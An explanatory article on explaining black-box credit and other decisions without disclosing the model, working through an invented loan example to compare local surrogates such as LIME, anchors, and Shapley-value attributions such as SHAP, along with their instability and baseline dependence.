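# Explaining black-box decisions without opening the model: local approximations and parameter-based explanations

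## What can be explained about a decision while the model stays closed?

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) research develops methods that help people understand what computer models do. Lenders, employers and public offices use models to decide, or help decide, who gets a loan, a job or a benefit. Some of these models are black boxes, meaning that people cannot follow how the input data lead to the result. The person the decision is about (the affected person) may still want an explanation, and several laws give some right to one. Researchers have developed ways to explain such decisions without describing the model's inner workings.

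### A refused loan

Take an invented lender that looks at two facts about each applicant: yearly income in thousands of euros, I, and the number of missed payments, M. Each such item of input data is a feature. The lender combines the features in a decision function, a rule f that turns a person's data into a score:

f = 30 + I − 5M − 0.2·I·M

The lender approves applicants who score at or above a threshold of 50 and refuses the rest. Ana earns 30,000 euros a year and has missed two payments, so her score is 30 + 30 − 10 − 12 = 38, and the lender refuses her.

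The 30, the −5, the −0.2, the unwritten 1 in front of I and the threshold of 50 are model parameters, the numbers inside the model. In a real credit model, a computer usually sets most of them by fitting the model to records of past customers. The last term of the formula matters more than its small coefficient suggests, because it makes the effect of a missed payment depend on income. A missed payment subtracts 5 points plus a fifth of the applicant's income in thousands, which is 11 points for Ana and 17 for somebody who earns 60,000 euros.

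### Too complex, or secret

This formula is simple enough to work out by hand. It is a black box to Ana only because the lender does not show it to her. In *Interpretability and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, Mittelstadt uses the term both when an observer has no access to a model's internals and when the observer has full access but finds them too complex to understand.

Neural networks are the usual example of a complex model. They contain huge numbers of numerical weights, and even in very basic networks the raw values mean nothing to a reader. Winston Maxwell and Bruno Dumas make this point in *Meaningful XAI Based on User-Centric Design Methodology* (2023), a study for the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE). They contrast neural networks with decision trees, which lead the reader through a series of if-then choices. A small decision tree is an interpretable model, one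 simple enough for a person to follow directly.

A score from the German credit agency Schufa can determine whether somebody gets a loan, a mobile phone contract or a flat. Schaaf (2026), in *Schufa*, says its exact calculation has until now been a closely guarded trade secret. Since 20 November 2026 the company has had to disclose what influences the score most. In March it had already announced a simpler version with twelve criteria instead of about 100, which consumers were supposed to be able to calculate themselves. But Hesse (2026), in *Neuer Schufa-Score*, reports that journalists at the broadcaster NDR and the newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung found further models alongside the new one, including a separate score for mortgages. n-tv's *Bericht* (2026) calls them invisible scores. The twelve criteria don't help a mortgage applicant if the bank uses a different score.

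An owner can end secrecy by publishing the rule, but publishing it helps much less with complexity. If Ana's lender used a neural network and sent her every weight in it, she still wouldn't know why she was refused.

### What Ana might be asking

"Why did you refuse me?" can be a question about the whole model, about Ana's result, or about whether the lender treated her properly.

A global explanation describes how the whole model works. Maxwell and Dumas compare it to the leaflet in a box of medicine, which covers the active ingredient, doses and side effects but not the condition of any one patient. For Ana's lender, the complete formula would be a global explanation, and so would a general statement that the score rises with income and falls with missed payments.

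We need a local explanation to show why a particular person got a particular output. Ana's score fell 12 points short, and her two missed payments left it 22 points lower than that of an applicant with the same income and a clean record. Someone can know this without knowing the formula. Mittelstadt makes the general point that explaining one output does not strictly require understanding all the relationships and weights inside the model.

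Even a perfectly accurate account of the model may not show whether the decision was justified. Ana's lender counts a missed payment more heavily against people who earn more. The lender may have a good reason for this rule, or the pattern may be an accident of old data, but the formula is the same either way. CERRE's study gives a more realistic example, in which an algorithm that recommends content may rely on which internet browser a person uses or how fast the person types. Saying so would truthfully explain the output, but it might not give a reason, if "reason" means a logical and defensible justification for using that factor.

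People also want explanations for different reasons. Some only want to understand what happened to them, and Mittelstadt notes that philosophers of science treat understanding as a good in itself. Others want a better result next time. The steps that would get them one are called recourse, and an explanation that supports recourse has to identify something the person can change. Ana, for example, can look for better-paid work but cannot undo her missed payments.

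Contesting a decision means challenging it as mistaken or wrongful in order to have it reviewed or reversed. Maxwell and Dumas describe two grounds, wrong input data and a faulty model, such as a biased one. Suppose both missed payments belong to another customer with the same name. Then Ana's correct score is 60, and the lender should have approved her. To find this out, she needs to see the data the lender used, and advice about raising her income would only distract her. A lack of transparency keeps people from contesting or appealing, according to *Operationalizing the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2024), a set of recommendations for putting American principles on automated systems into practice. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) credits the legal scholars Edwards and Veale with the objection that even a correct statement of how much each feature counted explains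 little of value to people who cannot act on it, whether by challenging the decision, getting wrong data fixed or objecting. This objection applies whatever the statute.

### The 2017 argument for leaving the model closed

In 2017, a working group of legal scholars, computer scientists and cognitive scientists at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center asked whether AI systems could give the explanations that American law already demands of people. In *Accountability of AI Under the Law*, Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues (2017) concluded that AI systems mostly could, and that nobody would have to reveal a system's internals.

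They began with the law. American law varies a great deal in when it asks for an explanation. A judge who hands down a criminal sentence must give one, while nobody can compel a jury to say why it believed a witness. But where the law does ask, it tends to ask for the same thing, namely whether and how certain inputs affected the outcome. The group turned this into a test. A useful explanation answers at least one of these questions:

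- What were the main factors in the decision?
- Would changing a certain factor have changed the decision?
- Why did two similar-looking cases get different decisions, or two different-looking cases the same one?

All three concern how inputs led to one outcome, so they belong to the local question above. They can provide evidence in a dispute about whether the decision was justified, but they do not settle it.

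Doshi-Velez and colleagues distinguish explanation from transparency. Nobody expects a human official to explain a decision by describing the signals in their neurons, which would be unreadable anyway. The group argues that a computer's decision can likewise be explained without a record of the bits that flowed through it, by running the model again with altered inputs and comparing the results. If a tester sets Ana's missed payments to zero and leaves her income alone, the lender's model returns 60 and an approval. The tester learns that the missed payments were decisive without seeing the formula. The group's own example is a loan applicant who suspects racial discrimination. A tester resubmits the application with only the race changed. If the outcome changes, race played a part. In the group's view, the law needs no further detail about the mechanism, so the lender can keep its trade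 secret.

For this to work, an explanation has to be local, because the factors that matter may differ from person to person. One application may fail because of payment history and another because of low income. The explanation also has to be faithful to what would happen if the facts were different. If a lender tells an applicant that income decided the matter, the applicant can reasonably expect to get the loan if their income goes up.

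The group put this into symbols by treating the explanation as a second system alongside the model. The model takes a person's data x and returns a prediction ŷ. The explanation system produces a human-readable rule, eₓ, which takes the same x and returns its own prediction ỹ. The explanation is locally faithful if ỹ equals ŷ for this person and still does when x changes slightly. Anyone who can run both systems can count how often they agree, and so measure how closely the explanation matches the model, which is called its fidelity. The group suggested that, because fidelity is measurable, a regulator could require faithful explanations in a certain share of cases, or only in certain contexts, and allow more complex logic elsewhere.

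The argument shows that an explanation can be informative without disclosing the model. How well this works in practice depends on several conditions, most of which the group itself lists. The inputs have to mean something to people, as income does but the brightness of a single pixel does not. Someone has to have stored the data behind the decision, which AI systems do not do automatically. It also helps greatly to know in advance which factors people will ask about, but in a lawsuit these often become clear only after the decision.

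A model can reconstruct a person's age or gender from proxies such as shopping data, so removing a sensitive feature does not guarantee that it has no influence. This limits the race test, because a model with no entry for race gives the same result whichever race the applicant has, even if the applicant's postcode carries much of the same information. Doshi-Velez and colleagues therefore want designers to be allowed to collect sensitive attributes solely for testing. They add that some discrimination is visible only in statistics over many decisions, and not in an explanation of a single case such as Ana's.

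They say less about who gets to do the testing. Ana cannot run the lender's model, so she depends on the lender, or on a regulator or expert with access, to try the variations and report the results honestly. The claim that the explanations will be good is also predicted in their work rather than measured. The prediction is based partly on the observation that developers already train models to avoid large, chaotic changes in output after tiny changes in input.

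The group also did not want an explanation for every decision, since explanations take time and money and may push companies towards models that are easier to explain but less accurate. It looked for three conditions: the decision affects someone other than the decision-maker, something useful can follow from knowing about an error, and there is some reason to suspect one. Ana's refusal clearly meets the first two. The third is hard to meet when the model is secret, because a person who sees neither the data nor the rule has little reason to suspect a particular error. However, the group accepts distrust of the decision-maker as meeting this condition when the stakes are high and the decision-maker could gain from deciding badly.

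In official guidance on the EU's data protection law, European regulators ask for meaningful information about the logic behind a decision, but not necessarily "disclosure of the full algorithm" (quoted in Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017, *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*).

### Two substitutes for an open model

If the lender can't or won't disclose its model, it can give Ana an approximation of how the output behaves around her case. A local surrogate is a simple model that imitates the black box near one person's data; the textbook chapter *Introduction to Instance-level Exploration* calls it a "glass-box" model. Shapley values, which come from game theory, divide the output among the features. They give each feature an attribution, a positive or negative share of the score measured relative to a reference person or group called the baseline. A counterfactual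 explanation states a change in the input that would have changed the decision, as in the test with Ana's missed payments. All of these are post-hoc explanations, which means that a separate procedure produces them after training without changing the model. They require the model's outputs but not its internals. Whether an approximation should be called an explanation is disputed.

The other substitute is a parameter-based explanation, which states a decision rule's model parameters or main factors and their weight. It comes from someone who knows the rule and reveals only part of it. For example, the lender could tell Ana that missed payments counted most and income second. The model would stay closed as long as the lender didn't give her the whole formula and the threshold.

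"Parameter-based explanation" is not a standard term, but *Explainable AI by BAPC* (2021) presents a closely related method. The method starts with a simple linear model, uses a more complex model to correct the linear model's errors, and explains a prediction by how the correction shifts the linear model's parameters. It is also a local surrogate, so parameter-based explanations and local approximations can overlap.

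The word "parameter" also has two meanings. To an engineer it is a number inside the model, such as the −5 in the lender's formula. In some laws it means a criterion. The European Union's directive on platform work, which covers people who get jobs through apps, requires companies to disclose the "main parameters" of their automated decision systems and the relative importance of each. A French decree on decisions by public bodies, the Journal officiel de la République française's *Décret no 2017-330 du 14 mars 2017* (2017), refers to processing parameters and, where applicable, their weighting, as applied to the person's situation. This wording makes sense only if a parameter is something that can have a weight, like income, rather than a number like −5, which is itself a weight. If Ana asked for the parameters of her decision, an engineer might send her 30, 1, −5, −0.2 and 50, while a lawyer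 who had read the directive would expect "income" and "missed payments", with some indication of which counted more.

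## How does a simple model fitted around one case explain it?

Even a complicated decision function can behave simply near one person's data. If Ana earns 1,000 euros more and nothing else changes, her score rises by 0.6 points, because the extra income adds 1 point, minus 0.2 for each of her two missed payments. One more missed payment would lower her score by 11 points. These slopes, 0.6 and −11, describe how the lender's model responds to small changes in her application.

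We can calculate the slopes because we have the formula. A local surrogate estimates them from the model's outputs alone. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced the best-known way of fitting one, LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). "Model-agnostic" means it works with any model.

### How LIME works

LIME goes through six steps for each case:

1. Recode the data into parts that people understand. In a text the parts are words, coded 1 if present and 0 if missing. For a table of data, such as loan applications, the usual software divides each feature into four brackets and codes a value as 1 if it falls in the same bracket as the applicant's.
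2. Create variations, by deleting random words from the text or drawing random values for income, missed payments and so on.
3. Put each variation through the black box and record the output.
4. Weight the variations, so that those closer to the original count for more.
5. Fit a linear model with only a few features to the weighted outputs.
6. Report the coefficients of this linear model as the explanation.

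Ribeiro and colleagues write the procedure as one optimisation problem:

ξ(x) = argmin L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g), over all g in G

Here x is the person's data, f is the black box and g is a candidate surrogate from a family G of simple models, such as all linear ones. "Argmin" means that LIME picks the g with the smallest total, and that g is the explanation, ξ(x).

The first term, L, measures how badly g imitates f near x. LIME takes the squared error for every variation z, multiplies it by a weight and adds up the results:

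L(f, g, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

Here, z′ is the recoded version of z. The weight πₓ(z) is exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²), where D is the distance between the variation and the person, and σ, the kernel width, sets the size of the neighbourhood. Suppose we vary only income and set σ to 10,000 euros. A variation 10,000 euros away from Ana's income then counts 37% as much as one at her exact income, and one 20,000 euros away counts 2% as much.

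The second term, Ω(g), penalizes complexity. In LIME it is zero if g uses at most K features and infinite if it uses more, so K, which the user chooses, is a strict limit. Finding the best K features exactly would take too long, so LIME selects them with Lasso, a regression method that pushes weak coefficients to zero, and then fits the final coefficients by least squares.

With the brackets from the first step, the coefficient for income compares being in Ana's bracket with being outside it, so she can't read it as points per thousand euros. If users turn the brackets off, the coefficients are slopes.

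Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether LIME finds the right features by applying it to models simple enough to check. These models sorted reviews of books and DVDs into positive and negative ones, using at most ten words for any review. LIME's ten-word explanations recovered more than 90% of the words that the models had used. The test did not check the sizes of the coefficients, and people need LIME for much more complicated models. Ribeiro and colleagues warn that if a model is highly non-linear even close to the person, there may be no faithful linear explanation. They suggest measuring how well the explanation fits the model's outputs on the variations and showing the result to the user.

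### A straight line for Ana

Suppose the lender turns the brackets off and samples evenly in a small area around Ana. LIME then fits this line:

g = 38 + 0.6·(I − 30) − 11·(M − 2)

A surrogate like this can answer what-if questions. In *Statistical stability indices for LIME*, Visani, Bagli and colleagues (2020) give the example of a customer who asks how many points an extra 5,000 euros a year would bring. For Ana, the answer is three. Visani and colleagues warn that a local surrogate is reliable only for small changes.

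Ana's line happens to be exact for large changes too, as long as only one feature changes. With no missed payments and the same income, both the line and the model give 60. But if she earned 50,000 euros and had no missed payments, the line would give 72 and the model 80. The model's output minus the line's is always −0.2·(I − 30)·(M − 2), which is zero when either feature stays the same. The line cannot represent how missed payments lower the model's output more at higher incomes.

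A surrogate that can bend would do better. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) tests one called HF-LIME, which also draws its samples from a ball around the case. The paper reports lower errors than LIME's across all the datasets and models it tested. But Ana would no longer get a single number for income.

### How large should the neighbourhood be?

Now suppose the lender also deducts 15 points from anyone who earns less than 25,000 euros. Ana earns 30,000, so her score is still 38, and with two missed payments she still needs 50,000 euros to be approved. The table shows what happens if we keep her missed payments at two, sample different incomes and fit a line.

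| Incomes sampled (thousands of euros) | Slope per thousand euros | Fitted score at Ana's income | Income at which the line reaches 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 to 32 | 0.6 | 38 | 50,000 euros |
| 10, 20, 30, 40, 50, all weighted equally | 1.05 | 32 | about 47,100 euros |
| 10, 20, 30, 40, 50, weighted with σ = 10 | 1.29 | 34.7 | about 41,900 euros |

The wide fit mixes the effect of income near Ana with a penalty that applies only to people poorer than she is. If she relied on this fit and took a job paying 47,100 euros, her score would be 48.3 and the lender would refuse her again.

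Weighting the five samples by closeness can't make up for the lack of samples close to Ana, and here it makes the problem worse. The samples at 10,000 and 50,000 euros lose almost all their influence, so the line depends mainly on the middle three, and the 15-point jump lies between two of them.

This matters because LIME's standard software draws its samples around the centre of the training data, not around the applicant, and relies on the weights to make the fit local. In the textbook chapter *LIME*, Molnar gives the default kernel width as 0.75 times the square root of the number of columns in the data, and questions where the 0.75 comes from. In one of the chapter's examples, a different width reverses the explanation. Molnar advises trying several widths and checking whether the results make sense, since nobody has a good way to find the right one. The distance measure is also somewhat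 arbitrary, because deciding who is close to Ana requires deciding how many euros of income count as much as one missed payment.

Laugel, Renard and colleagues (2018), in *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretability*, measured how much is lost this way. They trained random forests, which combine many decision trees, on four public datasets, including one on credit card defaults. For each case they fitted a surrogate, then checked how well it matched the forest on new points drawn from a small sphere around the case. On their scale, 1 is a perfect match and 0.5 is no better than chance. On the credit data, LIME averaged 0.67. Narrowing the kernel, with the width tuned for each dataset, raised this only to 0.70.

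Their own method reached 0.85. It searches outward from the person until it finds the nearest point where the decision changes, and samples around that point instead. This makes sense for explaining what separates a refusal from an approval. But the coefficients describe the model at the boundary, which may be some distance from the person. If the search for Ana ended at an income of 50,000 euros with two missed payments, the slope for missed payments would be −15 rather than −11.

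A change in the width can even turn a reason for refusal into a reason for approval. In *Regional Explanations*, Amoukou and Brunel (2026) trained a random forest on a German dataset of 1,000 credit applicants with 20 features, then ran LIME with two kernel widths, one half the other. A fifth of the coefficients changed sign between the two runs. They also found that, in an artificial model that switches between two formulas, LIME gave weight to a feature that the active formula did not use, much as the wide fit counts a penalty against Ana that doesn't apply to her.

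LIME is only partly reliable even when the black box is itself linear. *Explaining the Explainer* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) proved that, with enough samples, each coefficient is proportional to the feature's real effect, and features the model ignores get a coefficient of about zero. But the factor of proportionality differs between features and depends on the kernel width. Garreau and von Luxburg tested the function 10x₁ − 10x₂, in which both features matter equally, with eight irrelevant features added. At a width of 1, LIME's coefficients were about 11.4 and −4.1. At 0.53, the second feature disappeared from the explanation. They also showed that the surrogate generally gets the score wrong even for the person whose case is being explained, as in the second row of the table.

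The proof uses a slightly simplified version of LIME. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020), by the same researchers, analyses the default software and confirms the favourable result for linear models. For models that divide the data into regions, as decision trees do, it finds artefacts that can mislead. Many credit models are built from trees, so this second result is probably more relevant to loan applicants.

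When a model has many features, the nearest point is almost as far away as the farthest one, so the weights meant to define a neighbourhood no longer separate close cases from distant ones. Visani and colleagues saw this with a credit model that used 100 features. LIME gave many of the features low coefficients of almost equal size, from which a refused applicant would learn very little.

### Getting a different answer the second time

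LIME draws its variations at random, so two runs on the same person and model can give different explanations. One run might rank Ana's income as the most important factor and another her missed payments, and the lender could rerun LIME until it got an explanation it liked.

Visani and colleagues proposed two measures of this instability, both based on running LIME several times under the same conditions. The Variables Stability Index (VSI) is the percentage of selected features that two runs have in common, averaged over all pairs of runs. If one run selects income and missed payments and another selects income and age, that pair scores 50. The Coefficients Stability Index (CSI) checks whether the coefficients for the same feature agree across runs, allowing for sampling error. A lender needs both because two runs can select the same features but give them quite different weights.

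How unstable the explanations are depends on the settings. Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, ran LIME five times on each of 120 people from American census data, with 5,000 variations per run. The black box was a random forest that used 12 features to predict whether somebody earned more than $50,000. The median rank correlation between two runs was 0.944, where 1 means both runs ranked the features' importance identically, and the top three features typically stayed the same.

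However, the lines did not fit very well. The median R², the share of the weighted variation in the model's output that the line reproduces, was 0.545, and a fifth of the explanations had an R² below 0.5. Repeated runs gave largely similar explanations, so a check for stability alone would have missed the poor fit.

Taking more samples reduces the random noise. *Integrating Explainable AI in Medical Devices* (2025) describes a study that ran LIME 20 times on each case to steady the results. But keeping the neighbourhood small, as advised, requires more samples, because a narrower kernel gives fewer of them any real weight. *GLIME* (2023) proves a bound on the number of samples that is enough for LIME's coefficients to settle. The bound grows at least sixteenfold with each added feature, and cutting the kernel width from 1 to 0.5 multiplies it by about 160,000. This is a worst case, and Patel's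 results suggest that far fewer samples are often enough.

*OptiLIME* (2020) treats stability and fit as a trade-off and looks for the most stable explanation that still fits the model well enough. It measures stability with the VSI and CSI, and fit with R². *Green LIME* (2025) uses the statistical theory of experimental design to choose the samples, so it needs fewer queries to the black box.

More samples can't fix a surrogate that is wrong for other reasons. *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026) compared LIME with linear explanations that satisfy an additional constraint that LIME violates. On all four benchmarks, the constrained explanations had a lower error with 100 samples than LIME did with 100,000.

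Another way to avoid random variation is to fit the surrogate only to real cases from the training data. Visani and colleagues describe a 2019 method by Zafar and Khan that selects these cases by grouping similar people and finding the applicant's nearest neighbours. The same person then gets the same explanation every time. Using real cases also avoids a problem with LIME's usual sampling, which draws each feature separately and can produce improbable people, such as a 19-year-old with 30 years of work experience. But the surrogate may be a bad approximation where there are few real cases, so applicants with unusual circumstances get the least reliable explanations. The method also requires the training data, which an outside tester may not have.

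### Anchors: a rule instead of a line

A linear explanation doesn't show who else it applies to. Ben, for example, has missed three payments and is applying to the original lender (without the 15-point deduction). If he uses Ana's line, he will conclude that he needs about 68,300 euros a year, but the model requires 87,500.

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, proposed a method that replaces the line with an if-then rule. An anchor is a set of conditions that are true of the person and that almost guarantee the decision, whatever the person's other features are. The method describes each rule with two numbers:

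- Precision is the share of sampled cases meeting the conditions for which the model makes the same decision. Ribeiro and colleagues require at least 95%.
- Coverage is the share of all sampled cases that meet the conditions.

Suppose we sample 1,000 applicants and 200 of them have missed two or more payments. The lender refuses 180 of those 200. As an explanation of Ana's refusal, the rule "two or more missed payments" has 20% coverage, but its 90% precision is too low for an anchor. Adding "income below 50,000 euros" leaves 150 applicants, and the lender refuses them all. Coverage falls to 15% and precision rises to 100%, so the longer rule is an anchor. Ben can see whether it applies to him without arithmetic.

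To find such rules, the method starts with an empty rule and adds one condition at a time. At each stage, it keeps the ten most precise candidates and uses most of its queries on candidates that are hard to tell apart. It returns the rule with the largest coverage among those that reach the required precision with high probability.

Ribeiro and colleagues tried this on data from the loan website Lending Club, with a model made of 400 decision trees. One anchor was a FICO score (an American credit score) of 649 or less, which led the model to predict a bad loan. For scores between 649 and 699, the loan amount also mattered.

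Simulated users then applied an explanation of one case to other cases. Across three datasets and three kinds of model, the anchors gave the right prediction in 93% to 100% of the cases they covered. LIME's lines were right in 66% to 81% when applied to every case. This is a harsh test for LIME, whose lines are meant to be accurate only near the case they explain, but real users can't tell how far that accuracy extends. The anchors' higher precision often came with low coverage. For the tree model, an average anchor covered 28% of cases in the loan data but only 5% in a dataset on people released from prison.

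The precision also holds only for the kind of cases the method samples. *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations* (2019) describes a formal check that searches all possible inputs for a counterexample and finds one for most of the rules. This is expected, because the check is much stricter than requiring 95% precision on sampled cases, but a person who reads "if A, then refusal" may well think the rule always holds. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) proves that for trees of unlimited depth, the permitted exceptions allow any behaviour.

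Some faults in anchors come from the way the software searches for them rather than from the idea itself. *A Sea of Words* (2022) found that the default software sometimes put the word "indie" in an anchor for a text model that did not use the word. An exhaustive search would never do this. *Learning Model Agnostic Explanations via Constraint Programming* (2024) used a slower, more thorough search and got more precise rules than the original method on all 25 of its benchmarks.

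Anchors are least helpful in borderline cases, such as an applicant who only just misses a loan. Ribeiro and colleagues give an example from census data, in which the model gave a man a 57% chance of earning more than 50,000 dollars. Almost any change to his data would have changed the prediction, so the anchor needed nine conditions, including his country, race, age bracket, education and occupation, and it applied to hardly anyone else. They suggest that a LIME explanation may be better in such a case, even though users may apply it too widely.

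An anchor also doesn't predict the decision for people who don't meet its conditions. If Ana had missed one payment instead of two, the rule about two or more missed payments would no longer apply to her. Her score would be 49, and the lender would still refuse her.

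## How do Shapley values divide a decision among its inputs?

Clara applies to the same lender as Ana. She earns 50,000 euros a year, has never missed a payment and scores 80, which is 42 points more than Ana. Ana might want to know how much of that gap comes from her lower income and how much from her missed payments.

Changing one feature at a time doesn't show how much each one contributes to the 42-point gap between Clara's score and Ana's. Lowering the income on Clara's application to 30,000 euros reduces her score by 20 points, and adding two missed payments to her original application reduces it by 30, for a total of 50. Starting from Ana's application instead, Clara's income would add 12 points and Clara's clean record would add 22, for a total of 34. Neither total matches the gap because the effect of each feature depends on the other.

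### Averaging over every order

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley solved a similar problem in the 1950s, for players who win something together and must share it. A coalition is any group of players, and v(S) is the amount that the coalition S can win without the rest. In Shapley's solution, the players join one at a time, and each receives the amount they add to the winnings. This amount depends on who joined earlier, so each player's final share is the average of these amounts over all possible joining orders.

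For Ana, the features are the players. We start with Clara's application and switch the features to Ana's values one at a time.

| Order of switching | Change from income | Change from missed payments |
|---|---|---|
| Income first | 80 to 60: −20 | 60 to 38: −22 |
| Missed payments first | 50 to 38: −12 | 80 to 50: −30 |
| Average | −16 | −26 |

The attributions are −16 for income and −26 for missed payments, and they add up to −42. With d features, the general formula for feature i is:

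φᵢ = Σ [|S|! · (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)], over all coalitions S that do not contain i

Here |S| is the number of features in S. The second bracket is the change in the score when feature i joins S. The first bracket is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly the members of S come before i. With two features, this share is always one half.

Many other rules would also produce numbers that add up to −42. The usual argument for Shapley's is that no other way of dividing the full amount satisfies these three axioms:

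- **Symmetry:** two players who add the same amount to every coalition get the same share.
- **Dummy:** a player who adds nothing to any coalition gets nothing.
- **Additivity:** if we add two games together, each player's share is the sum of their shares in the two games.

Additivity is the hardest axiom to defend. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, quote a game theory textbook that calls it "mathematically convenient" and less innocent than the other axioms. Without additivity, a lender could give zero to dummy features, which never affect the output, and split the total equally among the others. Ana would then get −21 for each feature, and the rule would still satisfy symmetry and the dummy axiom.

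### SHAP is also a fitted line

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), now the best-known use of Shapley values for explaining models. They pointed out that six existing methods, including LIME, produce explanations of the same form, a starting value plus one number per feature. They argued that among explanations of this form, only Shapley values have three properties: local accuracy (the numbers add up to the model's output), missingness (a missing feature gets zero), and consistency (if the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every coalition, its number does not fall). LIME's usual settings break local accuracy, consistency or both.

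Lundberg and Lee also claimed that their proof did not need the symmetry axiom. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) gives a counterexample. A simple example is to switch income first every time, which gives Ana −20 and −22. This rule has all three of Lundberg and Lee's properties but does not produce Shapley values. Averaging over orders is therefore an additional choice to treat all features alike. Some researchers reject this choice, and Kumar and colleagues describe a proposal to count only orders in which causes come before their effects.

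Lundberg and Lee's other main result connects SHAP to the local surrogates of the last section. Let each feature be 1 if it has Ana's value and 0 if it has Clara's. There are four possible applications: Clara's own (80), Ana's own (38) and two hybrids (60 with only Ana's income, 50 with only her missed payments). Now fit a line that is exact for Clara and Ana and as close as possible to the hybrids:

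g = 80 − 16·(Ana's income) − 26·(Ana's missed payments)

The coefficients are the Shapley values. The line gives 64 and 54 for the hybrids, each 4 points too high, so SHAP matches Ana's total exactly but only approximates how the two features combine.

With more features, the fit weights each hybrid by (d − 1) / [C(d, k) · k · (d − k)], where k is the number of features with Ana's values and C(d, k) is the number of ways to choose k features out of d. With ten features, a hybrid with one of Ana's values gets 70 times the weight of a hybrid with five, and the same weight as a hybrid with nine. Unlike LIME, whose weights shrink with distance from Ana, SHAP fits a line that runs from the baseline to Ana, so its coefficients are not slopes near her.

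Exact computation soon becomes impossible, because each added feature doubles the number of coalitions. Two features have 4 coalitions, 20 have about a million, and 100, roughly the number Schufa's score used until this year, have about 10³⁰. Lundberg and Lee therefore proposed Kernel SHAP, which fits the line to a sample of coalitions. Sampling brings back some of the random error that affects LIME. Other versions of SHAP use shortcuts for particular kinds of model, such as decision trees.

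### Another baseline, another main reason

David or Eva could be the baseline instead of Clara. David earns 70,000 euros, has missed one payment and scores 81. Eva earns 50,000 euros, has missed two payments and scores 50, the minimum for approval. Some software also lets the user set every feature to zero in the baseline.

| Baseline | Baseline's score | Ana's income | Ana's missed payments |
|---|---|---|---|
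| Clara | 80 | −16 | −26 |
| David | 81 | −28 | −15 |
| Clara and David, averaged | 80.5 | −22 | −20.5 |
| Eva | 50 | −12 | 0 |
| Zero for both features | 30 | +24 | −16 |

Every row adds up to Ana's 38 points, and none contains a mistake. Yet her main problem is missed payments when she is compared with Clara, and income when she is compared with David. Compared with Eva, her missed payments don't lower her score, because Eva has missed just as many. Compared with an applicant who has no income, Ana's income counts in her favour.

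A lender that told Ana "your income mattered most" without naming the baseline would have given her an incomplete explanation. It could also choose the baseline that produced the most convenient reason. Some lenders send refused applicants reason codes, which are short standard phrases. If the lender derives these codes from attributions, they also depend on the choice of baseline.

In practice, the baseline is often the average over a sample of people. Kumar and colleagues interpret such an attribution as explaining why a person got their score rather than the average one. They object that the average may be a score that nobody got or expected. For someone who was refused a loan, a group of approved applicants seems a more sensible comparison, although the table shows that approved applicants differ too.

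Measuring the quality of explanations doesn't settle which baseline to use. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) compared eight definitions of Shapley values on five datasets, including credit data, and no definition was best on every measure. A baseline of zero did best on a common test that removes the top-ranked features and measures how quickly the model becomes uncertain. But its attributions did not match those from baselines made of real data.

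### Two ways to remove a feature

When the baseline is a group of people, the method "removes" a feature by averaging the model's output over that group's values for the feature. The result depends on who is in the group.

Suppose half of all applicants have Ana's data and half have Clara's, so the average score is 59. Marginal removal replaces an input with values drawn from all applicants, regardless of what we know about Ana. To remove her missed payments, we combine her income with two missed payments half the time and with none the other half. The resulting Shapley values are −8 for income and −13 for missed payments.

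But nobody in this group earns 30,000 euros and has a clean record. If the lender's model gave such a person 20 points instead of 60, no real applicant's score would change, but Ana's attributions would become −18 for income and −3 for missed payments. Income would replace missed payments as the main reason for her score.

Kumar and colleagues give a similar example with three features, the third of which is the product of the other two. Replacing only the third almost always creates an impossible case, unlike anything the model was trained on. Developers can exploit this to hide discrimination by building a model that discriminates on real cases but not on these artificial ones.

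Conditional removal averages only over people who share the features we still know, so it uses no invented people. Everyone in the group who earns 30,000 euros has missed two payments, and everyone who has missed two payments earns 30,000 euros. Either fact alone therefore leads to the score of 38, and Ana's income and missed payments each get −10.5.

However, conditional removal can credit a feature that the model never uses. For example, a second lender might give 60 points to people with no missed payments and 40 to everyone else. Half of its applicants have missed payments, so the average score is 50. Those applicants all live in the north of the city, and the rest all live in the south. For a northerner with 40 points, marginal removal gives −10 to missed payments and 0 to the district. Conditional removal gives −5 to each, because the district alone is enough to predict the score.

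Whether this is a fault depends on the purpose. If a model uses postcode as a stand-in for race, a conditional attribution can give race a share of the score even though race is not an input, and Kumar and colleagues note that some researchers want this. But the size of the share depends on which features the analyst lists, so two fairness audits of the same model could report different numbers. If we leave the district out of the example, missed payments get the full −10 again.

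Oliveira e Silva and colleagues describe the choice as a tension between being "true to the model" and "true to the data". Conditional removal is also much harder to compute, because it requires estimating the distribution of the missing features for every coalition. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP values with conditional averages, but Kernel SHAP assumes that the features are independent, which in practice means marginal removal. An applicant therefore cannot tell from the name "SHAP value" alone which kind they have received.

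### Cases built to mislead

Some objections apply whatever the baseline and however the method removes features. Kumar and colleagues consider a model that multiplies together independent features that each average zero. Shapley values give each feature an equal share of the output, whatever the feature's value. If two features have values of 10 and 0.1, the output is 1 and each gets 0.5. Kumar and colleagues accept that Shapley values make intuitive sense for additive models, in which each feature contributes separately. They advise against using Shapley values for other models, except in narrow settings where the numbers have a clear interpretation.

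Xuanxiang Huang and Joao Marques-Silva make a stronger claim, first set out in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023). They call a feature relevant if it belongs to some minimal set of the person's features that guarantees the prediction, whatever values the other features take. Such a set is like an anchor with no exceptions. A feature in no such set is irrelevant, and changing the prediction never requires changing it. They then look for models whose Shapley values contradict this classification.

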